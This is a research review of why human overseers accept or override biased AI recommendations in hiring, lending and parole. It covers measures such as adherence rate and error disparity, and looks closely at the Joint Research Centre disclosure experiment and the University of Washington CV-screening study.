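# Organisational incentives and human oversight of biased AI recommendations

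## Human oversight of AI recommendations: terms and measures

In human oversight of AI recommendations, an AI system proposes a decision about someone, and a person, the overseer, accepts or rejects it before it takes effect. Employers use it to choose whom to interview, banks to decide whom to lend to, welfare agencies to pick claims to investigate, and courts to decide whom to release. Part of the overseer's job is to stop biased recommendations, and in some places the law requires an overseer for this purpose. Recommendations are biased if they systematically favour or disfavour a group, or lean towards one outcome, for reasons the decision should not depend on. Overseers often fail to stop biased recommendations, and researchers disagree about why.

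### From data to decision

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people, recruited online in the United States, to act as recruiters. Participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview, with or without an AI system's picks. Four of the five candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two of them Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth had a CV written for a different job, so anyone who chose that candidate was presumably not paying attention. The researchers made up the AI's picks, which let them control the bias. For well-paid jobs, participants produced a mostly White shortlist about 49% of the time when they saw no picks, 90% of the time when the AI recommended only White candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended no White candidates.

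Bias can enter a working system's recommendations at every step of their production, starting with the training data. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes how a British medical school in the 1980s built a program from its old admissions files. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background, as the staff who made the earlier decisions had done. Bias can also enter through the choice of what the system predicts. An employer who wants "good" staff might have it predict who will rarely be late. If applicants from immigrant families tend to live further from work, that choice counts against them however well they do the job.

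Most systems produce a score, so someone must also set the cut-off above which the score becomes a recommendation. If one group's scores cluster just below the cut-off, lowering it by a point improves that group's prospects and hardly affects anyone else's. The overseer then reviews the recommendations, and may have prejudices of their own or may approve them without scrutiny. Finally, the employer sets rules for the overseer's work. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports that managers at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, tell recruiters to contact 15 to 25 candidates for each vacancy and to spend less time on each one in busy periods. Both rules affect how closely a recruiter looks at a candidate whom the system ranked low, though neither mentions gender or race.

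### How overseers respond

An overseer overrides a recommendation when their final decision differs from it. The adherence rate is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of staff at a child-welfare hotline, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where people act on a wrong recommendation despite contrary information within reach, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. A researcher could measure commission errors by selecting cases in which the file plainly contradicts the recommendation and counting how often overseers followed it. Omission errors are harder to find because someone has to review the cases that nobody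 flagged.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. It often sets in after people have seen the machine make a mistake. In the data, an overseer with this tendency would make less accurate final decisions than the tool recommended, and would mainly override recommendations that were correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnostic work, such as flying aircraft or reading medical tests, where a person could in principle check the answer. Researchers have found algorithm aversion mostly in forecasts of what people will do. Hiring, lending and bail decisions all involve such forecasts, so studies of diagnostic work may be a poor guide to them.

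Selective adherence means following a recommendation mainly when it agrees with one's own beliefs or prejudices. A sign of it is that people follow recommendations at different rates for two groups whose members have the same score. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023) cites Stevenson and Doleac's study of Virginia judges who received a risk score before sentencing. Among defendants with high-risk scores, the judges were more likely to be lenient towards White defendants than towards Black ones.

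Overreliance is accepting a recommendation in a case where one's own judgement would have been better. It is the hardest of the four to measure, since the researcher has to know what the overseer would have decided alone. Experimenters usually ask for an answer twice, once before the advice and once after. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only where the person's first answer was right, the AI was wrong and the person switched. Where the first answer and the advice agree, the researcher can infer nothing about reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used a before-and-after procedure and 20 relied on novices. Few workplaces are likely to record a first answer. At Jobindex, for example, the recommendations are on the screen before the recruiter has searched for anyone. Field researchers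 therefore have to rely on comparisons with the years before the tool arrived, or with cases in which it went wrong.

### Why a high adherence rate proves nothing

An overseer who accepts 95% of recommendations may be paying no attention or may have a very good tool, and the acceptance rate alone is not enough to tell which. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with a tool that is right in two of three cases and an overseer who follows it in two of the three. At this adherence rate, accuracy is 100% if the single override falls on the tool's one mistake, but 33% if it falls on a case the tool had right. By the same arithmetic, an overseer who follows this tool 90% of the time will be right in between 57% and 77% of yes-or-no decisions, and one who always follows it will be right in 67%.

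Good oversight depends on which recommendations the overseer overrides. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separately measures how often people follow the AI and how well they distinguish good advice from bad. To do this, it compares real participants with an ideal one who follows the AI just as often but chooses the best occasions to do so.

Overall accuracy can mislead too. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in word puzzles. Some participants saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They were about as accurate as participants who had no AI, but they needed less evidence before answering yes, so their mistakes shifted towards false alarms. A fraud office with the same shift would accuse more honest people, and its accuracy figures would not show it.

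### Two measures of unfairness

Outcome disparity is a difference between groups in how often they receive a given decision. Error disparity is a difference between groups in how often the decision is wrong. Suppose a welfare agency has 100 claims from group A and 100 from group B, and in each group 20 claims are fraudulent and 80 are honest. The agency's tool flags 20 claims from group A (12 fraudulent and 8 honest) and 28 from group B (12 fraudulent and 16 honest).

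The outcome disparity is 28% minus 20%, or 8 percentage points. The error disparity is measured among honest claimants only. The tool flags 8 of 80 in group A (10%) and 16 of 80 in group B (20%), a gap of 10 percentage points. An overseer reviews the flags and can clear any of them. The table shows four overseers with different habits.

| What the overseer does | Flagged, A and B | Outcome disparity | Honest people flagged, A and B | Error disparity | Adherence rate |
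|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every flag | 20% and 28% | 8 points | 10% and 20% | 10 points | 100% |
| Checks files and clears half the mistaken flags in each group | 16% and 20% | 4 points | 5% and 10% | 5 points | 94% |
| Gives only group A the benefit of the doubt and clears 6 of its mistaken flags | 14% and 28% | 14 points | 2.5% and 20% | 17.5 points | 97% |
| Clears 8 flags in group B to even up the totals, 4 of them mistaken | 20% and 20% | 0 points | 10% and 15% | 5 points | 96% |

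Review preserves the gap in the first row, shrinks it in the second and widens it in the third. The adherence rates don't show this. The overseer who does the most damage has a higher rate than the one who does the most good. In the last row the outcome disparity has vanished, but honest people in group B still face a greater risk of investigation. That overseer also let four fraudulent claims go, so the agency now misses 60% of the fraud in group B, up from 40% before review, while it still misses 40% in group A.

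Neither measure is enough by itself. Outcome disparity is easy to compute because it doesn't require knowing who was really honest, but it can reflect a real difference between groups. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) note in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* that where groups differ in how many members qualify, a selector can equalise selection rates by picking unqualified people. Error disparity deals with that problem but requires knowing the truth about each case, which organisations often never learn.

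At Jobindex, recruiters' review of AI recommendations reduced an outcome disparity. Kaya and Bogers divided the selection rate for women by the rate for men, so that 1 means parity. Across 37,070 vacancies where recruiters opened the AI's list, the ratio was 0.71 for the candidates at the top of the list and 0.79 for those whom recruiters contacted from it. The recruiters then searched for more people by hand, and the ratio for everyone they contacted reached 0.85. The comparison is fairly solid because it covers the same vacancies before and after review, although recruiters chose which lists to open. It is unclear how they narrowed the gap, since the search results hid names, photographs and gender. The ratio also includes every available CV, whether or not it suited the vacancy, so part of the remaining gap may come from the different occupations that men and women work in. Jobindex does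 not know who was hired, and the study did not measure error disparity.

Small samples can also make a measure of bias misleading. Daish and colleagues had each of 48 people decide 8 parole cases alone, 16 with AI recommendations, and 32 with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The average gap between Black and White candidates in how often a participant denied parole fell from 27 percentage points to 19 and then to 14, and the researchers concluded that the charts made decisions fairer than unaided judgement. But they measured only the size of each person's gap, not its direction, and when someone makes few decisions, chance alone usually produces a gap. A participant who tossed a coin for every candidate would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 20 over 16 and 14 over 32. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers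 of cases did not matter, but their results are close enough to the coin-toss figures to suggest that, on this measure at least, most of the improvement came from giving participants more cases.

Human review can widen a gap between groups even when the tool is fair. Suppose loan officers working alone approve 50% of creditworthy applicants from one group and 70% from another, and a new tool recommends approving 80% of creditworthy applicants in both. An officer who follows the tool only for the favoured group approves 50% and 80%, so the gap grows from 20 points to 30. Ge and colleagues prove what conditions a tool must meet to rule this out, whichever recommendations the overseer follows. For every type of applicant, the tool must approve the disadvantaged group at least as often as the overseer already does and the advantaged group no more often, and its own gap must not exceed the overseer's.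 A tool that approved 60% of creditworthy applicants in both groups would meet these conditions, but it would turn down more creditworthy people than the 80% tool. This illustrates the conflict the paper finds between this kind of safety and accuracy.

### Two explanations

Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes Wagner and colleagues, who wrote that people often rubber-stamp a computer's proposal because they lack "the time, context or skills" to decide properly. The phrase combines two explanations that need different remedies.

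One explanation for why overseers accept biased recommendations is that they lack knowledge or skill. They may not know that the tool is biased, may not recognise bias when they see it, or may not be able to judge a case well enough to trust their own judgement over the tool's. Training could supply the missing knowledge or skill. Disclosure, which means telling overseers about the bias before they decide, could also do this and is cheaper. If this explanation is right, informed overseers should override more of the biased recommendations and still accept the sound ones, whatever their workload.

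The rival explanation is that overseers know enough and respond sensibly to organisational incentives. These are the pay, targets, workload, blame and approval rules that affect what overseers gain or lose by accepting or overriding a recommendation. Judging a case independently takes time and attention. An override may need a supervisor's signature, and people can reduce their own responsibility by following the computer's advice. Only the organisation can change these conditions. On this account, adherence should change when the incentives to override change, even if nobody has learnt anything new.

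Older research gives the incentive explanation some support. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased overreliance. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that automation bias falls when people have less to keep in mind and when they feel accountable for their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with task, interface and accountability. Accountability gives people a reason to check recommendations when they must justify every decision, but a reason to accept them when they must justify only overrides. A little evidence also suggests that knowledge is not a reliable safeguard. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, participants who knew more were better at spotting themes, but the recommendations lowered their standard of evidence just as much as other participants'.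 The participants were lay people, so the same may not be true of experienced loan officers.

The two explanations are hard to distinguish because most settings involve both conditions. Participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues did not know that the AI was biased and had only four minutes, so their behaviour fits either explanation. A useful test has to vary one condition and hold the other constant.

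Both remedies might also fail. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people who are free to depart from algorithmic advice still tend to do so in the wrong cases, and that some show racial bias in how they use this discretion. If that is true of overseers generally, an organisation could train them well and give them ample time, and their overrides could still make its decisions worse.

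## A hiring and lending experiment in which overseers were told of the bias

In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether telling overseers about an AI's bias would change their decisions. The question mattered to the Commission because Article 14 of the EU's AI Act relies on human oversight to protect people's rights. One group of hiring and lending professionals was warned that relying on their AI might lead them to discriminate. This group followed the AI's recommendations as often as another group followed those of an AI designed to be fair, which suggests that overseers may not accept biased recommendations simply because they don't know about the bias.

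Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues described the experiment in a 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and more fully in a 2025 report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*.

### Applicants, models and overseers

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant did two tasks. For the hiring half of the experiment, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four small numbers as they could, and on average they got 61 right. For the lending half, they played a trust game, in which they decided how much to repay if a banker lent them 100 points and the loan grew to 300. They were free to keep everything, but the average repayment was 108 points. Applicants also gave their age, gender, nationality, education and income,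 and answered questions about motivation and self-confidence, which the researchers turned into an "interview score".

The team then trained models to predict from these details who would come in the top 30% on each task. The generic AI used all six details, while the fair AI left out gender and nationality and used the other four. The team had first tried a subtler method, giving some training examples more weight than others, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time. Leaving a characteristic out is a crude remedy because other characteristics can stand in for it. If the women in the sample earned less than the men, for instance, a model that favours high earners would still tend to favour men. Experts who discussed the study at a workshop also doubted that excluding sensitive details guarantees fairness.

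In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals then acted as overseers. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Of these overseers, 460 worked without an AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Most pairs set a man against a woman of the same nationality, or an Italian against a German of the same gender. The applicants were real people who earned a few extra euros only if overseers chose them, so those rejected because of discrimination lost money.

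### What the overseers knew

Overseers in the generic group read that the system's programmers had included the effect of gender and nationality in the grades, and that relying on the system might therefore lead them to discriminate. Those in the fair group read that relying on their system would ensure they did not discriminate. Both groups learnt that they could ignore the grades.

A table then showed what the AI rewarded. For the generic AI, it listed gender as highly important, with men preferred, and nationality as of low importance, with Germans preferred. Overseers could see the bias again in every pair of applicants, because each detail had its own grade, from two minuses to two pluses. An overseer might see a plus next to "male" and a minus next to "female", with an overall grade underneath.

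This disclosure was much stronger than a line of small print. One comprehension question asked whether the system discriminated by gender or nationality. About a third of the people who started the survey failed comprehension questions and were left out of the sample, so those who remained had probably read the instructions with some care.

Even so, overseers with the generic AI rated it as no less fair than the other overseers rated the fair AI. The warning may have had little effect on them, or they may have seen nothing wrong with using gender to predict how many sums someone could do. When the researchers asked whether it was acceptable in this survey to choose an applicant by gender, the average answer was between "no, rarely" and "yes, sometimes".

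### What following the AI was worth

Overseers' pay depended on how well they chose. In hiring, an overseer received four points for every correct sum by one of the applicants they had picked, minus a wage of 100 points. In lending, the overseer received whatever the applicant paid back. A hundred points were worth €4.30. Overseers did not lose money for discriminating or have to justify their choices.

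These rules gave overseers a reason to follow either AI, and a stronger reason to follow the biased one. The researchers recorded an accuracy of about 0.91 for the generic models and 0.845 for the fair ones. A model that predicted a poor result for everyone would have scored about 0.70, since only the top 30% counted as good. The table shows how the applicants overseers chose performed on average, and how those the AI recommended would have performed.

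| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring: correct sums by the applicants chosen | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: correct sums by the applicants recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Lending: points repaid by the applicants chosen | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: points repaid by the applicants recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy figures may overstate how well the models would perform with new people. The team used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on most of the data and checks it on the rest, instead of testing the models on a separate set of applicants. The generic AI's lead over the fair one could therefore shrink or vanish in real use. The lead was real within the experiment, because overseers were choosing among the same applicants whose results had been used to build the models.

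Overseers working alone did about as well as if they had picked at random, and those with an AI did no better. According to Gaudeul and colleagues, most overseers would have earned more by following either AI every time. But the gains would have been small. In hiring, following every recommendation would have added about 84 cents to a payment of roughly €6 with the generic AI, and about 22 cents with the fair one. In lending, it would have added 43 cents with the generic AI and 33 cents with the fair one. Overseers also got no feedback on their choices or the AI's, so they could not have learnt from experience that following it would earn them more.

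### A weak pull from both AIs

The researchers preregistered a prediction that overseers would follow the fair AI more often than the generic one, but they found no difference. Neither AI had much influence. Even when two applicants were two grades apart, the widest gap, overseers chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they ignored the grades. Overseers would reach 55% if they followed the AI in one pair out of ten and ignored it in the other nine.

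The centre's two summaries for a wider audience describe this very differently. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Ten months later, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that they were just as likely to follow advice from either system. Both are accurate, but someone who read only the second might well think that overseers approved whatever the AI proposed.

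Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that making the bias transparent was insufficient "to deter or moderate its use". The generic AI still influenced overseers who had read the warning, so the warning did not deter them altogether. But the experiment cannot show whether it moderated their reliance, because everyone with the generic AI received the warning. Testing this would have required two groups with identical biased recommendations and a warning for only one of them.

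Overseers also relied so little on the AI that a warning could not have reduced their reliance by much. If it had halved the generic AI's influence, adherence at the widest gap would have been about 52.5% instead of 55%, a difference that is easy to miss. Recommendations had a far larger effect in the CV-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues, where participants did not know of the bias. But the task, participants and pay were also different, so disclosure may not be the reason.

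### Which applicants gained and lost

Without an AI, overseers slightly favoured women. In one of the report's regressions, which hold the applicants' other characteristics constant, they chose the woman over the man about 54% of the time. They were also about 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant from the other country than one from their own.

With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but German overseers' bias against Italians persisted even though the fair AI did not grade nationality. Leaving a characteristic out of an AI's assessment gives overseers no particular reason to stop acting on it.

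With the generic AI, choices shifted towards men and towards Germans. It is less clear whether women ended up at a disadvantage. According to both Gaudeul and colleagues' conference paper and the summary of the longer report, a preference for women turned into discrimination against them. According to the report's detailed results, the generic AI reduced an existing bias against men, and bias against women appeared mainly among male overseers. If the detailed account is right, the biased AI may have narrowed the overall gap in outcomes between men and women, but only because its bias opposed the overseers' own. An organisation that looked only at its totals could mistake the narrower gap for good oversight.

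The nationality result is clearer. Overseers with the generic AI were less likely to choose Italians. The change was larger among Italian overseers, who had shown no bias against Italians when they worked alone.

The generic AI gave gender much more weight than nationality. Yet its gender grades only marginally influenced overseers' choices, while its nationality grades clearly moved them towards Germans. Professionals may be more alert to sex discrimination and so may have discounted the gender grades. If so, disclosure helped a little with the bias they already knew to look out for. This is speculation, since the experiment did not vary how alert people were.

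The screen showed a grade for each characteristic, so an overseer could have used the generic AI without discriminating by ignoring the grades for gender and nationality and relying on the other four. Overseers were warned that relying on the overall grade might lead them to discriminate, but they were not told how to correct for this.

### How overseers can ignore an AI and still absorb its bias

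Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that overseers were subject to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. This is compatible with the finding that the overseers' choices moved towards the generic AI's bias, because following an AI only occasionally can be enough to reverse a slight preference. Suppose overseers working alone choose the woman in 54 out of 100 pairs, and an AI then recommends the man in all 100. If they follow it in ten pairs and decide the other 90 as before, they will choose the woman in about 49.

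The overseers' behaviour fits algorithm aversion in one respect, since they would have earned more by following the AI's advice. But they had no evidence that the AI was any good, and the researchers did not give another group the same advice from a human colleague. The overseers may have been just as reluctant to follow advice from a person.

The researchers also argue that overseers adhered to recommendations selectively, overriding them partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. Before the choices began, they had asked each overseer which type of applicant they favoured and how much it mattered. Overseers who said they preferred women or Italians chose them more often. This link was about equally strong with no AI, the fair AI and the generic AI.

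That result eases a worry that the economist Khan raised in 2023, that a fair and accurate AI could help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman would produce 7 units of work and a man 6, and a recruiter will hire the woman only if she is at least 2 units better. With an accurate AI, the recruiter learns that she is better by only 1 and hires the man. A recruiter working alone has to guess, and might mistakenly put her at 8 and him at 5 and hire her. If removing such errors had a strong effect, overseers' preferences would have influenced their choices more with an AI than without one, but they did not.

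The same result is weak evidence for selective adherence, because overseers' preferences would also govern their choices about as much as before if they ignored most recommendations of every kind. The comparison of men and women is better evidence, since the generic AI's bias towards men influenced male overseers more than female ones. The nationality results in the report's main analysis are evidence against selective adherence, since Italian overseers shifted towards German applicants more than German overseers did, but a later passage states the opposite.

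### Employers' interests and the limits of the interviews

After the experiment, the researchers held one-hour interviews with 13 overseers who volunteered. The overseers chose between applicants while thinking aloud, then saw what the AI recommended and heard how the researchers had trained it.

The interviewees mostly saw it as their job to represent their employer's point of view, and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it was part of company strategy. One asked whether to take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Another, asked whether the recommendation was fair, judged it on pragmatic as well as ethical grounds. Most did not know whether their own company had an organised way of preventing discrimination, especially by AI.

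One interviewee said that staff making credit decisions could depart from the AI's risk assessment if they had a good justification, such as having spoken to the customer and judged them credible. This working rule requires staff to justify overriding the AI but not following it, which is the kind of organisational incentive that the experiment left out.

Interviewees also thought they were better than an AI at weighing how a person's circumstances fit together, but Gaudeul and colleagues suspect the opposite may be true. The grades on the screen came from a tool that splits a model's output into a separate contribution from each characteristic, which made the models look simpler than they were. This explanation was designed to help people judge the AI, but it may have led them to underrate it. Interviewees asked instead for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on how past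 decisions had turned out.

The report concludes from interviews that overseers go along with an AI's discrimination when it serves their organisation's norms and aims. The experiment did not test this, because everyone within each sector had the same pay rule and nobody had a manager or a target to meet. The report also recommends bias training and guidelines for overriding the AI, but the study tested neither.

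There is some reason to doubt what the interviewees said about themselves. In the experiment, how much overseers said they relied on the AI was not significantly related to how much they had followed it. In a questionnaire, the full sample of overseers rated fairness about as important as choosing the best performers, which doesn't suggest that they put the employer first. The interviewees may have been unusual, or people may answer differently once they picture their real employer.

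The experiment also fits somewhat poorly with a simple version of the incentive explanation, because overseers mostly did not follow the AI even though pay favoured doing so. But little money was at stake and overseers had no information on their performance, so the result is limited evidence about workplaces where overriding can affect someone's career. It does suggest that rewarding good outcomes will not produce much adherence unless overseers can see that the tool improves those outcomes.

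### Other attempts to make bias visible

Daish and colleagues added bias charts to their parole experiment. A dotted line showed the direction and size of the AI's ethnic bias, and bars showed which details contributed to it. A short video explained how to read the charts. The effect of disclosure should be judged by comparing decisions made with the AI and the chart to decisions made with the AI alone. The researchers report only a marginal improvement in fairness in that comparison, and the extra decisions that participants made with the chart could account for it.

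The charts could not have helped participants make better decisions. The researchers generated the bias figures randomly and balanced them against the recommendations, so an AI whose chart showed heavy bias was right exactly as often as one whose chart showed little. This kept the experiment tidy, but participants who took the warnings seriously and overrode the "biased" AI more often would not have been more accurate.

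Daish and colleagues report that participants became better at deciding whom to refuse. On average, 45% of their refusals were correct when they worked alone, 53% with the AI and 63% with the charts. But overall accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout, and the 45% figure looks odd. Half of the candidates went on to reoffend, so if participants working alone were right in 60% of all decisions, more than half of their refusals, taken together, must have been correct. The low average may come from how the researchers scored people who refused few candidates or none, which would matter less as the number of decisions rose.

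The effect of disclosure may also depend on who receives it. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Jussupow and colleagues on a gender-biased AI that explained its output. Only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes in society chose to rely on it less. This is consistent with the weak effect of the gender grades among the HR and banking professionals, and it would mean that disclosure works best on people who already have some understanding of the bias. Training might give others that understanding, though the experiment does not show that it would.

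Another study cited in the report, by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh (2024), suggests why people who know of the bias might still comply. Decision-makers do not necessarily feel guilty when they follow a biased algorithm. The proposed explanation, drawn from research on obedience, is that people who carry out an instruction hold whoever gave it responsible. If overseers see the AI's recommendations as their employer's instructions, they may take a warning about bias as information about the employer's choices, without changing their sense of their own duty.

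General warnings seem to be even easier to disregard. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that highly educated users frequently ignored fixed disclaimers on AI output, or interpreted them as transparency. It recommends warnings tied to specific claims and proportionate to the risk. The finding applies only loosely here, because those disclaimers did not name a bias against any group, whereas the Joint Research Centre's warning did. The grades also repeated that warning in every pair, so vague wording cannot explain why overseers kept giving the generic AI as much weight as the fair one.

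## Experiments in which overseers were not told of the bias

Participants in the University of Washington's CV-screening experiment did not know that their AI was biased, and they followed it far more closely than the Joint Research Centre's overseers followed theirs. However, the two experiments differed in more than disclosure, and overseers in other experiments have resisted biased advice without any warning.

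### The Washington experiment

Wilson and colleagues told participants that they wanted to find out which AI tools behave most like human decision-makers, and whether such tools make hiring more efficient. They did not mention race. Each participant screened candidates either for well-paid jobs such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, or for low-paid ones such as housekeeper or usher.

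ChatGPT wrote the candidates' work histories. Forty people rated how well each history suited the job, and the researchers kept the four most similar histories for each job. They then added names and memberships to signal race, such as the name Gary O'Brien or a stint as treasurer of an Asian student union. All the candidates were men. The matching was approximate, since each history received only about five ratings, but participants working without an AI showed no significant racial preference.

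Every participant made four shortlists, with four minutes for each. They made the first without an AI. In the other three, which came in random order, a green tick or a red cross next to each candidate showed whether the AI recommended an interview. One set of recommendations was neutral, with one White and one non-White candidate ticked. Another was severely biased, with ticks for both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The third was moderately biased, at a level copied from three real language models. When these models ranked the same CVs under different names, they put White names near the top significantly more often than Black ones in 44 of 48 tests. Some participants saw this moderate bias in its original direction and others saw it reversed.

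The 575 people recruited completed 2,300 shortlists. The researchers discarded 345 because the participant had picked the unqualified fifth candidate, and another 429 because the AI's recommendation rates had been set wrongly for the first wave of participants. That left 1,526 shortlists from 528 people. The table shows how often White candidates got two of the three places. The AI's rate of favouring them is averaged over the comparisons with Black, Asian and Hispanic candidates, and the participants' rates are estimates from a statistical model.

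| AI recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI favours White candidates | Well-paid jobs: participants do | Low-paid jobs: AI favours White candidates | Low-paid jobs: participants do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
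| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias towards non-White candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

### What 90% means

The effect on candidates' chances of an interview was smaller than the 90% figure suggests. Two White and two non-White candidates competed for three interviews, so one group always got two and the other got one, even if the participant followed the AI completely. When the AI severely favoured White candidates for well-paid jobs, a White candidate's chance of an interview rose from about 75% to 95%, and a non-White candidate's fell from 75% to 55%. This outcome disparity of 40 percentage points is still very large.

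Participants shortlisted both White candidates 90% of the time with the AI's recommendations and 49% of the time without any, so the 90% figure overstates the AI's influence. The rise is what one would expect if they followed the AI in about eight shortlists out of ten and chose as before in the other two. The same calculation for the Joint Research Centre's overseers gives one pair out of ten, so the difference between the experiments is still very large.

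Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, also had participants act as recruiters. They were members of the public, and they most often reported having a small amount of experience in hiring or managing people.

### Participants who departed from the AI

Participants' shortlists were 9 to 15 percentage points less lopsided than the severely biased recommendations. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), a University of Washington press release, interprets this as a sign that any awareness of the bias was too weak to cancel it. But the difference is poor evidence of awareness. When an AI favours one group every time, participants can depart from it only towards the other group, so anyone who did so because they preferred a particular CV would also have made their shortlist less lopsided.

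When the AI's bias is moderate, participants can depart from its recommendations in opposite directions and still match its average. The researchers concluded that people copied the AI's moderate biases almost exactly, but similar averages do not show that participants agreed with it on each shortlist. This is clearest with the neutral AI. For well-paid jobs, participants favoured White candidates at nearly the same rate as it did, but they had also done so without any AI, so they could have ignored it altogether.

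Participants also had very little chance to notice the severe bias, because each saw only one severely biased set of recommendations. An AI that chose two of four equally good candidates at random would pick two from the same group a third of the time. A single screen with ticks for two White men and crosses for two Black men is therefore weak evidence of bias. An employer looking at hundreds of shortlists could easily spot the pattern.

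The AI influenced even participants who thought little of it. After finishing, participants rated how good its recommendations had been and how important in their decisions. Among those who rated the recommendations poor, severe bias towards non-White candidates reduced the probability of a mostly White shortlist for well-paid jobs by about 45 percentage points. Among those who rated them unimportant, severe bias shifted choices by about 49 points on average when it went against common stereotypes, but by only 4 when it matched them, as when the AI favoured White candidates for well-paid jobs.

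Wilson and colleagues suggest that these participants discounted the stereotypical bias because it was more obvious. In the press release, Wilson said, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." Among participants as a whole, however, the more obvious bias had no less effect. Severe bias towards White candidates shifted their choices for well-paid jobs by 41 points, and the reverse bias shifted them by 40. The evidence of discounting comes from an exploratory analysis of people who rated the AI after using it, and some of them may have called it unimportant because they had just disagreed with it.

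### The implicit association test

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening candidates, and the others afterwards. In this test, people sort words and faces (or surnames) as fast as they can, and the software measures whether they are quicker when, say, White faces share a key with words like "capable". Many employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

Participants who took the test first made less stereotypical choices. Their preference for Black and Hispanic candidates was about 13% higher for well-paid jobs, and their preference for Asian candidates was about 13% lower for low-paid jobs. The University of Washington reported these two results as a 13% drop in bias and suggested that companies might reduce bias by including such tests in hiring training.

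The order of the tasks significantly changed how differently participants treated well-paid and low-paid jobs. But when the researchers compared the groups pair by pair, for instance on well-paid jobs alone, none of the differences was significant. The 13% figures are therefore a trend in the data, and the true effect for any one kind of job could be much smaller or zero.

Even a real shift of this sort would not mean better oversight. Someone who becomes keener to shortlist Black candidates for well-paid jobs will more often override an AI that favours White candidates, but will also more often agree with one that favours Black candidates. Wilson and colleagues checked whether taking the test changed how strongly participants responded to the AI, and report no significant effect. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices either. If taking the test helped, the most likely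 reason is that it brought stereotypes to mind shortly before the decision, and a simple reminder might do the same.

### Selective adherence in the Netherlands

The Washington participants followed bias in either direction, which suggests that they were not just using the AI to justify their own prejudices. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for this use of AI in three Dutch experiments, published together in 2023. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of each one's performance and other evidence that conflicted with it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

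In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than to follow the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that there was no evidence of automation bias. But their test was narrow, because it would not have detected people who deferred too readily to both sources.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result. It also tested for selective adherence by varying the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, so the bias came from how they used the advice rather than from the advice itself.

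*Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) describes this as a greater tendency to rely on automation when it confirms a stereotype. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no significant difference between algorithmic and human advice, so the same teachers would probably have done just as badly if a colleague had written the predictions.

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They also showed no special deference to the algorithm, but the selective adherence did not replicate. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran this experiment soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and they suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

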